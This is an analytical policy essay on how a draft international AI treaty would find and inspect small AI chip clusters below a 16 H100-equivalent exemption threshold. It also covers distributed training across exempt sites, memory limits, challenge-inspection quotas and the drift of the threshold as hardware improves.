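The search for small clusters begins with mandatory reporting. All owners of clusters above the limit would have to declare them to their own government, which would share the information with the treaty's technical body. Scher and colleagues also rate other methods by how well they work on clusters of different sizes. The table below gives their ratings of three methods for foreign verifiers and their target dates for having clusters of each size monitored. The training times use their assumption of 8-bit speed at 50 percent.

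| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellite and aerial images | Electricity data | Sales records | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Day 100 |
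| 16 | 2 years | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Not useful | Not useful | Not useful | Never |

The two remote methods don't help find clusters of 100 or fewer chips. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 16 use about 11 kilowatts, which is too little to require special power lines. Authorities need records and people to find a cluster this small. They could collect several years of sales data from chipmakers, distributors and server manufacturers, interview technicians, keep watch on repair shops and the black market, or pose as buyers and sellers of chips. Whistleblowers could report hidden chips in return for protection and asylum abroad.

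Most of these methods are easier for a government to use at home than for foreign inspectors. Police can search a building or run a sting operation, while foreign inspectors might see only samples of the sales data. Oddly, the authors rate sales records as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of 16, but only somewhat useful to domestic authorities. They may be thinking of secret government projects, which they expect to have bought chips through traceable channels at some point. Even so, the foreign rating seems too generous for small clusters, because a sales record can show that a government agency bought 400 chips without showing which 25 rooms they are in.

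The 16-chip limit is easier to enforce against private owners than against states. A government that wants to comply has many ways to find a cluster that a company is hiding. But if the government itself is hiding chips in small rooms, foreign verifiers have to rely on spies, whistleblowers and discrepancies in sales figures.

New chips would be easier to track than those already sold, because a few companies make nearly all of them. The draft requires monitoring of every new AI chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared cluster. Read literally, this means no new chip could go to an exempt site. Exempt compute would then shrink as the existing chips wear out, which the authors think typically takes a few years. A university could keep its old exempt server but could not replace it with a new one. Yet the draft also requires states to watch for new clusters that private buyers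 assemble from loose chips, which suggests that small sales would continue. The literal reading would eventually solve much of the small-site problem, but it would be very hard on small owners. A milder rule could let them buy new chips if the seller reports the serial numbers and delivery address.

### Deadlines and staged declaration

The treaty text gives each state 120 days to find, list and consolidate all its covered clusters, and requires an updated list at least every 90 days. The phases in the table are slower, giving authorities until the second year to find all the clusters between 16 and 100, as much as 20 months after the treaty deadline. The phases might be intended for clusters that owners conceal, since under the plan owners should have reported all covered clusters by day 100. But a government that found an unreported laboratory in the second year would reveal its own breach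 of the 120-day rule, so it would have a reason not to search very hard.

The slow phases also leave time for banned training. A hidden cluster just under 100 H100-equivalents would take about 118 days to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, so it could finish six before the end of the second year. This may be tolerable, because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Chips that stay hidden after the search ends are more dangerous, because their owner can use them for years.

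The paper also discusses setting the legal deadlines in stages. States might declare and centralize data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. The duties would then grow with the inspectors' ability to verify them. The paper cites as a precedent the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which did not ban underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

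They think the drawback is that states would have more opportunities to hide chips. The owner of 500 H100s who expects to declare them in three months could spend that time spreading them over 34 rooms. Officials would be at the major data centers from the first day to prevent this, but nobody would be watching a cluster of 500. The draft also requires 14 days' notice and approval before any transfer of chips, but this is hard to enforce for chips not yet on any list.

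A full count at the start would avoid most of this drawback, because inspectors could then tell if 500 chips later disappeared. The visits and the moves could still happen in stages, so inspectors could focus first on the few sites that could complete a banned run within days.

The expectation that most chips would quickly come under monitoring depends on how many are at small sites. Scher and colleagues estimate this by extending a curve from a dataset of AI supercomputers down to small clusters. This method is probably reliable for large data centers but not for server rooms.

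### Would 64 be safe, or is 16 already too many?

A common-sense objection is that 16 H100s are far too few to be dangerous. The largest known training run at the time of the draft used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 16 H100s running at half their peak 16-bit speed would need about 2,000 years to repeat it. Since no existing model has caused a catastrophe, a critic might exempt any cluster that would need at least 50 years to match that run. If better algorithms cut the required computing to a tenth, that standard would exempt clusters of up to about 64 H100s.

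With 8-bit training, which the draft assumes, the 2,000 years fall to 1,000 and the 64 chips to 32. The estimate also depends heavily on algorithms. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the critic's tenfold allowance covers only about two years of progress. After six years, 16 H100s could match the 2025 run in 16 months. The draft's restrictions on AI research are meant to stop this trend, so the 2,000-year figure is reassuring only if they succeed.

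The objection is mainly to the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 500 times smaller than the largest known run. With 64 H100s, an owner could complete a banned run in six months, so a limit of 64 would undermine the ban. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* justifies the low training limit by citing fundamental uncertainty about how much training creates dangerous capabilities. Someone who finds this too cautious should first argue for a higher training limit. If the ban started at 10²⁵ FLOP, 160 H100s would need two years to reach it, and the same reasoning would support a limit of 160.

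In the invented country, raising the limit from 16 to 64 chips would exempt the 2,000 sites with 30 chips each and save 8,000 of the remaining 11,200 inspector-days. But a violator would then need to combine only seven exempt sites to assemble 400 H100s, down from 25.

The draft agreement raises the concern that 16 H100s may be too many and mentions 8 as a possible lower limit. A version of the treaty accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a footnote in that version's *Article II* says that 16 is twice the limit the book considers clearly safe. With 8 H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes four years instead of two, and the banned amount of post-training takes about five months.

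Halving the limit to 8 H100s would not protect for long if algorithms kept improving. At a threefold gain per year, less than eight months of progress would cancel out the reduction. After three years, only a limit below one H100 would give the protection that 16 gives today. The reduction is less necessary if the research restrictions work, and soon insufficient if they fail. The authorities would also have to search for clusters of 9 to 16 chips, which are even harder to find than larger ones. A cut to 8 makes the most sense as a response to a single advance in algorithms that is unlikely to be repeated.

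The draft allows for such a response, since the head of the technical body can change the limit immediately in an urgent case, but the change expires after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. States get four times as long for the first count. If small sites had never declared their chips, the authorities would hardly have begun searching for them when the emergency rule expired, whereas an existing list of those sites would show on the first day which owners have more than eight chips.

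### Twenty challenge inspections a year

The main international check on an undeclared exempt site is a challenge inspection. Under the draft, any state can request one, but the request requires credible information about dangerous AI activities and approval by consensus of the Executive Council. The host state then has 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave, which is important for a cluster small enough to fit into a van. No state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, unless the council agrees on a different number.

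Twenty inspections a year is very few compared with the likely number of small sites. The invented country has 5,000 sites below the limit, so visiting each of them once would take 250 years. If a violator used 25 of them, with 16 H100s each, the 400 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, assuming separate sites could train one model without loss of speed. If inspectors picked 20 of the 5,000 sites at random, they would have about a 10 percent chance of visiting at least one of the 25.

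Challenge inspections are meant to be targeted, and 20 might be plenty if each followed a good lead. With an accurate tip from a whistleblower, inspectors might need only one. But satellite images and electricity data provide no leads on sites this small. A state that wanted to waste inspections could also create false leads, for example by delivering server racks to harmless offices.

Even a visit to the right room may prove little, because the inspectors would find 16 H100s, which the owner may lawfully have without declaring them. To establish a breach, they would need evidence that the chips had been used together with those in other rooms or to exceed a training limit. If they had to inspect all 25 rooms to get it, the yearly quota would run out after 20, and the violator would have time to erase the records in the remaining five.

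The requirement for consensus could be a greater obstacle than the quota. The council initially consists of the United States and China, so either can block an inspection on its own territory. The inspected state must also approve the members of the inspection team. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well, but a service that suspects a particular room still cannot send anyone inside if the host refuses.

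Routine visits would avoid both the quota and the veto. If the 5,000 small sites were on a list, inspectors could visit a random 5 percent of them each year. These 250 visits would take 1,000 inspector-days and raise the chance of reaching at least one of the violator's 25 sites within a year to about 72 percent.

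## Training one model across many small sites

The example of 25 rooms with 16 H100s each assumed that the rooms could train a model as fast as 400 chips in one building. They would be slower over ordinary internet connections, and until recently the difference was so large that scattered small sites posed little risk. Newer training methods have reduced that difference. The largest documented training run over the internet used about half the amount of computing that the draft treaty would ban.

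### Why training normally needs fast links

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in many small steps. To use many chips at once, developers usually give each group of chips a full copy of the model and its own share of the training text. In each step, every group calculates how its share of the text would change the parameters. The groups then exchange these changes, average them and apply the result, so all copies stay identical.

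Exchanging changes between sites is slow because each set is about as large as the model, or tens of gigabytes for a model with billions of parameters. Chips in a data center finish a training step in less than a second, and the links between their machines carry hundreds of gigabits per second. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) put an internet connection at hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousandth as much. A single exchange could then take tens of minutes, while the chips sit idle. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years over a typical home connection.

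When sites exchange changes after every step, the whole run also has to wait for the slowest site. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta could swap in spare chips and restart from a saved copy. A network of scattered sites with unreliable connections would stop far more often.

### Working with slow links

The most common remedy is to exchange changes less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their results. Epoch AI reports that the researchers reduced the number of exchanges by a factor of up to 500 with only a small loss in performance. Developers can also compress the changes before sending them.

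Some groups split the model instead of copying it. Each site holds a few of the model's layers, runs the text through them, and sends the intermediate results to the next site. This lets machines with little memory help train a large model, but they have to send data constantly. In *Agora*, Pluralis Research had to shrink this data about a hundredfold before internet connections could carry it.

Copies of a model that train separately for a while drift apart, and averaging them wastes some of the work. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the example of two copies that descend parallel valleys, where lower ground means a better model. If a hill separates the valleys, the average of the two copies may end up on the hill.

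The waste grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, *n* copies need 1.5^(log₈ *n*) times as much compute as a single cluster, or about 1.9 times for 25 sites and 6 times for 10,000. The 25 rooms would then take about 54 days to do the equivalent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run, instead of 29. Epoch calls this extrapolation naive, but if it is roughly right, spreading a run over a few dozen sites delays a violator by only a few weeks.

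Further training of an existing model, called post-training, is easier to spread across sites. In one common form, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training reinforces the better ones. Much of the work is generating attempts, which separate machines can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The startup Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for its model INTELLECT-2, according to Epoch AI. Slow links between sites therefore help least in enforcing the draft treaty's ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP.

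### Runs over the internet so far

Large companies already train models across several sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, expect more of them to do so because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, at over 96 percent of the speed it had measured in a single data center. But each data center had about 1,500 chips, more than 90 times the draft treaty's limit, so the result is weak evidence about training across server rooms.

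*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to the case that matters for a threshold. It describes training a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and an automated system scored each participant's contribution and paid for it. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with at most 20 at a time. Exchanging data took so little time that the chips could spend about 94.5 percent of each round computing.

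The resulting model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent. Covenant-72B did a few points worse on two tests of common-sense reasoning. Training over the internet can therefore produce a model roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, but Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far behind the best models of 2026.

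Each participant in Covenant-72B's training needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together have the computing power of about 20 H100s, so every site would have been above the draft's exemption limit of 16. But twenty such sites have about 400 H100-equivalents in total, the same as in the example of the 25 rooms. To qualify for the exemption, a violator would have to divide a similar amount of hardware into slightly smaller portions.

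The table compares Covenant-72B with three other runs. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text).

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 sites at a time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 sites at a time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines in total |
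| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 chips in 5 data centers |

Avraham and colleagues describe Pluralis-8B, the run that used the smallest sites. Most of its 330 machines had consumer graphics cards, and none held the whole model. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40 days of training, yet the network achieved 63 percent of the efficiency of an H100 cluster. But the run was small, and at the same pace the network would have needed more than four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

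Orion-100B had more parameters than any of the others but received very little training. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls it a demonstration of the system and says his company, Macrocosmos, stopped it after about two days because of the cost. The run also split the model and reached about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one place. Cruz argues that the approach behind Covenant-72B has diminishing returns beyond a couple of dozen sites. Macrocosmos sells a rival approach, but Epoch's figures on drifting copies are consistent with his claim.

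In a company press release, 0G Labs (2026) claims that its Orion-100B, a model with 107 billion parameters from July 2025, was trained earlier and is larger than Covenant-72B. Model size alone is a poor measure of these efforts, because the number of parameters does not show how much training took place. 0G Labs developed the technology with China Mobile, the world's largest mobile network operator, so interest in such methods is not confined to hobbyists and startups.

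### Volunteers and governments

Epoch AI's December 2025 review concludes that training over the internet is technically feasible at the scale of the largest models, but that the groups now attempting it are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. Their largest runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest models of the time. The computing used in such runs had grown about twentyfold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading companies. At those rates, the groups would need five and a half years to catch up.

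Epoch doubts that today's networks can keep growing this fast for so long, and it uses older networks to estimate how large they could become. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A network that fast could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Investment in the machines that run Bitcoin totals about $30 billion, and a similar sum spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch infers from these cases that today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger.

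The forecast is less reassuring for a treaty with low limits, because a group can break the rules by training a model far smaller than the largest ones. A volunteer network as large as Folding@home could perform 20 times the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and training Covenant-72B already took about half the limit.

Governments also avoid the main problem volunteer projects face, which is persuading thousands of people to contribute expensive hardware. A government can buy chips, order state companies to buy them, or take over chips that universities already own. It can run every site itself, so it doesn't need to check whether participants are cheating or replace those who leave. Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" if one organization coordinates several sites, and "decentralised" if a community contributes the chips without a central coordinator. By their definition,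 a government's secret project would be distributed training, which is easier to organize.

The companies that could afford to train this way have no reason to do it, since a large data center uses the same chips more efficiently. Under an agreement, a violator would have a reason, because inspectors can find a large data center. A government might accept the extra cost and lost efficiency to keep its training secret, so the forecast about volunteers is a poor guide to what states would do. Unlike an open project, however, a government must keep its network secret from the people who supply and maintain it.

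### What exempt clusters could train together

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulation to estimate what a violator could achieve with clusters within the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. It extends the efficiency losses measured in published experiments to larger runs. The simulated violator has ordinary internet connections and about two years. The table shows the cheapest hardware with which the simulated network passed each of three thresholds from proposed or existing rules, after subtracting the losses from training at separate sites. The last column shows how much computing a single well-planned cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

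| Threshold | Where it applies | Hardware cost | Equivalent run in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban in the draft treaty | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The cost rises much faster than the computing. Passing 10²⁵ FLOP costs about 19 times as much as passing 10²⁴, and passing 10²⁶ costs more than 120 times as much as passing 10²⁵. The models also get worse for the amount of computing used. A small site has too little memory for a large model, so the violator has to train a small one on far more text than is efficient. For $3.8 billion, it would get a model that a normal data center could produce with about a fifth of the computing. Rahman thinks this comparison is too harsh when the amount of extra text is moderate, because small models are cheaper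 to run and many developers overtrain them on purpose.

The two-year limit follows from the pace of progress. A long training run is pointless if a rival can start later with better chips, better algorithms and more money, and finish first. Rahman calculates the longest worthwhile run with a formula from Epoch AI, *T* = 1/(*g*H + *g*S + *g*I), where the three terms are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Hardware performance per dollar now grows 1.37-fold per year, algorithmic efficiency threefold and spending 3.5-fold, so the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months. Under the draft treaty, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6, 50 and 3 percent respectively, which raises the limit to 740 days.

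An agreement that slows AI progress therefore makes slow, hidden training runs more worthwhile. But longer runs would also give the inspectorate more time to find them, which might persuade a violator to use more chips and finish sooner. Rahman reports that six-month runs would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins.

Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. The simulation's main efficiency figures come from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. Rahman applies them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to up to 250 times as many copies. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would also use about 200 times as much computing as Covenant-72B. With more cautious assumptions about the efficiency lost by splitting a model, the quality-adjusted result for a network of 2,000 sites is 49 percent lower. The $3.8 billion figure could easily be wrong by a large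 factor.

The estimate for 10²⁴ FLOP is much more reliable. A training run of that size would take only about twice as much computing as Covenant-72B, and the estimate hardly depends on distributed training. Under the draft's assumptions, a single cluster of 16 H100s could do that much computing in two years. At Rahman's prices, which cover whole servers and not just chips, the simulated hardware costs about twice as much as one such cluster, so a violator would need very few sites.

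Some of Rahman's other assumptions favor the violator. The simulation assumes that there is enough good training text for any run and that every site finishes its share on time. Its costs cover only hardware, but a real project would also have to pay for buildings, electricity, staff and secrecy. The simulation also assumes no new methods, which disadvantages the violator because researchers are still improving them. Covenant-72B compressed its data almost ten times as much as the simulation had originally assumed, with negligible loss of quality, and Rahman updated the simulation to match.

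### A limit on memory

Some chips have far more memory than an H100 for the same speed. Under a limit on speed alone, a violator could fill an exempt site with them and train a larger model there. MIRI added the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes in April 2026 to prevent this.

Rahman calculates that this would more than halve the size of the largest model that fits in an unregistered cluster. A violator could train a smaller model for longer than is efficient, or split a larger one across several sites, which is also less efficient. Either way, the violator would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality.

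MIRI wrote in April that the memory limit "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models. Rahman's paper, which MIRI published in May, puts the increase at roughly 50 percent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The two estimates may refer to runs of different sizes. If the hardware for a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs $31 million without the memory limit, it would cost about $46 million by the paper's estimate and just over $60 million if the cost doubled. Neither amount would deter a government that had decided to cheat.

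The memory limit would also not affect the cheapest violation. The clusters in Rahman's estimate for a 10²⁴ FLOP run already comply with it, so that run would still cost $1.6 million. The limit's effect on larger runs depends on how inefficient it is to split a model. The Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B runs both split the model and reached nearly two-thirds of data-center efficiency or speed. They were far smaller than the runs in Rahman's simulation, but if similar results hold at larger scale, the memory limit will cost a violator less than MIRI expects.

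The limit would burden few lawful owners. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, half the permitted amount, and most research workstations have less. The main benefit is that a hidden network would need more sites, each of which gives the inspectorate another chance to discover it.

### More sites, more witnesses

A single hidden data center needs one building and one trusted team, while a network of several hundred rooms needs landlords, electricity contracts, deliveries and technicians at every location. Suppose each room has a 1 percent chance per year of exposing the operation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* rooms does so within a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18 percent for 20 rooms, 63 percent for 100 and more than 99 percent for 500.

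The 1 percent figure is invented, and the rooms' chances of exposure would not be fully independent. A government could tell its technicians that they are maintaining ordinary servers, and most might never suspect anything. But the calculation shows why a rule that forces a violator to use more sites can be worthwhile even if it adds little to the cost. This protection is weakest against a violator that wants to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, because it needs very few rooms. With two rooms, the chance of exposure is 2 percent.

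Rahman recommends four measures against distributed training. The ratings are qualitative judgments, not the results of tests.

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

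Rahman rejects two other measures. He rates monitoring of internet traffic "very low" against both private groups and states. Caps on connection speed could hinder private groups, but only by slowing the internet for everyone, and a state could easily avoid them.

Whistleblower programs could start at once because they need no changes to the chips. Rahman suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes anonymous reporting channels. But an employee of a secret state project risks far more by talking than an employee of a private one, and a foreign reward program may be unable to reach or protect that person.

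Purchases leave traces as well. According to Rahman, a network able to match the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) would need about $441 million of hardware. A private buyer in a market economy could hardly hide spending on that scale, even by splitting it into small orders, because banks already look for customers who split payments to avoid reporting rules. The $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be easier to hide, since it is closer to the equipment budget of a few university laboratories. Governments can also hide much larger sums in a military budget.

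A challenge inspection of one room may turn up evidence that leads to the others. But some training methods let a run continue when a few sites drop out, so Rahman advises inspecting all suspected sites at the same time instead of one after another. The draft's quota of 20 inspections per year would rule this out for a large network.

The registry has the best combined rating because it does not depend on finding the rooms. Distributed training wastes computing, so a violator needs more chips than it would in one building and must keep more of them out of the records. The location checks would measure how quickly a chip responds to servers at known places, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light. If thousands of chips stopped responding, that would also be a warning. Existing chips lack this function and owners cannot add it to many of them, so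 the registry would have to rely on reports and serial numbers while those chips remain in use.

Records of past sales could miss many hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips made so far can be traced to the company that owns them. Further work could probably trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. At Rahman's price of about $800,000 for 16 H100s, the $3.8 billion in the most expensive case would buy roughly 75,000 chips. The records would have to be more than ten times as precise to rule out even that network, and one or two clusters would still be too small to detect.

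Some experts doubt that any such system can last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. It cites the critic Mueller, who thinks that AI computing is ordinary distributed computing and that controlling it would require controlling all such infrastructure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects that even modest progress in distributed training could force inspectors to monitor small clusters very invasively.

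Kryś and colleagues point out that the new methods change where developers can use chips but do not reduce the number they need. This is a good reason to count chips rather than monitor what every small cluster computes, but the count would have to include the small clusters. If owners report only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, a violator can build its network from chips that nobody has to register, and the measure that Rahman rates highest will miss those chips.

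## Small buyers: server rooms, edge devices and smuggled chips

Most owners of a few AI chips are hospitals, universities, engineering firms and people who play video games, and they have no plans to train a large model in secret. A reporting threshold sets how many of them have to deal with an inspectorate, and if the threshold stays fixed, that number grows with each generation of chips. Smugglers also buy chips, sometimes in lots as small as a university's, and the cases against them give some idea of how much computing power can go missing this way.

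### AI hardware outside large data centers

The typical AI server in a company's server room contains eight data-center chips, the same ones that cloud companies install by the thousand. A bank or hospital may own one such server, and a university may have several, shared by its research groups. Demand from outside the giant cloud companies is growing. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia attributed the growth of its data-center sales in the quarter that ended in January 2026 mainly to customers other than its five largest. Neoclouds probably account for much of this growth, however.

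Workstations are desk-side computers with one or a few AI chips. Some have more memory than an H100, which has 80 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation card has 96 gigabytes, and its small DGX Spark desktop computer has 128. Gaming cards have less, such as 32 gigabytes on an RTX 5090 and 16 on an RTX 5080. They calculate quickly for their price, but their small memory and slow links to other cards make them awkward for training large models. The Pluralis-8B run, which mostly used gaming cards, showed that such training is still possible.

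Edge devices process data at its source. Examples are cameras that look for defects on a factory line, driving computers in cars, and equipment at mobile phone masts. Each has a small fraction of an H100's computing power, but they are numerous. If a carmaker had sold a million cars, each with a twentieth of an H100's computing power, together they would have 50,000 H100-equivalents, more than any single site in the invented country. They would still be a poor training network, because mobile connections are slow, each computer has room for only a small model, and drivers would notice the drain on their batteries.

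Harack and colleagues' Oxford report expects rules on mobile AI devices to face severe political barriers. Checking a car or a phone means inspecting someone's private property, and some mobile devices belong to armies. Since each device adds so little computing power, an agreement could exempt them as long as they stay in ordinary use. Without that condition, someone who owned a thousand car computers could wire them together in a basement and remain exempt. The draft treaty would cover those linked computers because it counts their combined computing speed, whatever the maker calls the chips.

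### One new server crosses both limits

The draft treaty's two limits are 16 H100-equivalents of speed and 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The table compares these limits with eight-chip servers for each of four successive Nvidia models, with speed measured at 16-bit precision.

| Chip | Year announced | H100-equivalents in eight chips | Memory of eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 2.5 | 640 GB |
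| H100 | 2022 | 8 | 640 GB |
| H200 | 2023 | 8 | 1,128 GB |
| B200 | 2024 | 18 | 1,536 GB |

The B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, performs about 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 0.989 quadrillion for the H100, and has up to 192 gigabytes of memory. One standard B200 server therefore exceeds both limits. Six B200s would fit within both. Seven would total 15.9 H100-equivalents, just under the limit on speed, but their 1,344 gigabytes of memory would exceed the memory limit.

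In the invented country, 5,000 sites have four H100-equivalents each and 2,220 sites are above the limit of 16. If AI servers stay in use for five years, as Smith and colleagues assume, about 1,000 of the small sites replace their hardware each year. If half of them bought a B200 server, 500 more owners would have to declare each year. After five years, the number of declared sites would rise from 2,220 to 4,720, even if nobody built a new data center. Visiting the additional 2,500 sites would take 10,000 inspector-days a year, almost doubling the workload of 11,200. If all 5,000 small sites bought such servers, the threshold would no longer exempt anyone.

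The extra work would have some benefit, because 2,500 sites would no longer be exempt. But these sites would still belong to hospitals and laboratories doing much the same work as before. Many owners would not realize that an ordinary hardware replacement had changed their legal status, and inspectors would find it harder to pick out deliberate violations among thousands of honest mistakes.

The draft's requirement to send every new chip to a declared cluster would prevent most of this drift if states applied it literally. But it would not cover the Blackwell chips that small owners already have or buy second-hand.

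### Raising the limit with the hardware

One remedy is to raise the limit as chips improve, so that ordinary owners stay exempt. A single small increase would do little harm. If the limit were 20 H100-equivalents and enough memory for one B200 server, an exempt site would need 19 months instead of two years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, at the speed the draft assumes.

Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers, but a limit defined as two standard servers would already allow 36 H100-equivalents. An exempt site could then finish the banned run in less than 11 months. Exempting any single machine would be worse, because a cabinet with 72 Blackwells can count as one machine. Such a cabinet has about 180 H100-equivalents and would need roughly two months for the same run.

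The limit could also be indexed to prices. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, and the computing power this sum buys is growing by 37 percent a year, according to Rahman. A limit that kept pace would reach 77 H100-equivalents after five years, enough to finish the run in five months. Rahman assumes that under the draft treaty hardware would improve by only 6 percent a year. At that rate, the limit would reach 21 H100-equivalents after five years, and the run would take 18 months. Indexing is therefore fairly safe if the agreement slows hardware progress, but it is also less necessary in that case.

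The case for a fixed limit is that the computing needed for a violation does not depend on what the newest server contains. That amount falls as algorithms improve, so raising the limit for owners' convenience would move it in the wrong direction.

A compromise is to keep the declaration threshold fixed but visit a smaller share of the smallest sites as their number grows. The inspectorate would still know where the chips were. Checking forms from 2,500 additional sites would take about 310 working days at an hour per form, while visiting the sites would take 10,000 inspector-days. Sellers could help by telling buyers when a machine exceeds the threshold, since they know its specifications and the buyer may not.

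### What a site can do without a network

Several uses of AI chips need no connection between sites, so the difficulty of training over the internet does not limit them. The simplest is running copies of an existing model. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, slightly too much for one H100 server but well within the memory of a B200 server. Each site needs to receive the model only once, and the sites can then work on different tasks without exchanging anything.

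For this use, total exempt compute matters more than the size of each site. The 5,000 smallest sites in the invented country have four H100-equivalents each. If these are H100s, each site has 320 gigabytes of memory and could run its own copy of a model with 200 billion parameters. A government that took over all of them could run 5,000 copies in parallel. A lower threshold per site would reveal more of this capacity, and an aggregate cap would limit it.

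Sites can also use a model to generate training data for another model, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Suppose a site with 16 H100s produces 10,000 tokens per second. At about four bytes per token, it needs to send only a third of a megabit per second, which almost any internet connection can carry. A hundred such sites could generate 1.1 trillion tokens, as many as Covenant-72B trained on, in about 13 days. Training the new model would still require either a large cluster or a network of sites. A rule that counts only the operations in the final training run would leave out those used to generate the data.

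Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on selected examples, needs very little computing. Fine-tuning a model with eight billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 1/2,000 of the level at which the draft treaty starts monitoring. Four H100s would finish in 20 minutes at the draft's assumed speed. That much training can change how an open model behaves, for example by making it comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

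No workable threshold would prevent this kind of fine-tuning, because even a threshold of one H100 would leave enough hardware exempt. The danger depends mainly on how capable the starting model is, so controls on the release of powerful models would do more than counting chips more strictly. This is an argument against lowering the threshold for chip inspections just to cover fine-tuning.

### Two machines on a desk

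*Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (Iyer, 2026) describes an experiment at Grambling State University in Louisiana that trained a language model from scratch on two DGX Spark desktop computers, which are at the lower end of this hardware. The model had 896.5 million parameters and trained on 5.22 billion tokens in about four days.

This took about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The draft treaty's ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, about 36,000 times more. The estimate is rough because about half of the parameters are in lookup tables that need little arithmetic. At the same pace, the two machines would take almost 400 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A violator would need about 400 such machines to reach it in two years, even if linking them caused no loss of efficiency.

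A 200-gigabit-per-second cable also gave the two machines a much better connection than separate sites would have. This is eight times the speed at which the draft treats linked machines as one cluster. The experiment is therefore evidence about small hardware, not about training over the internet. Iyer makes no claim about how efficiently the pair worked, because nobody recorded a comparable run on one machine.

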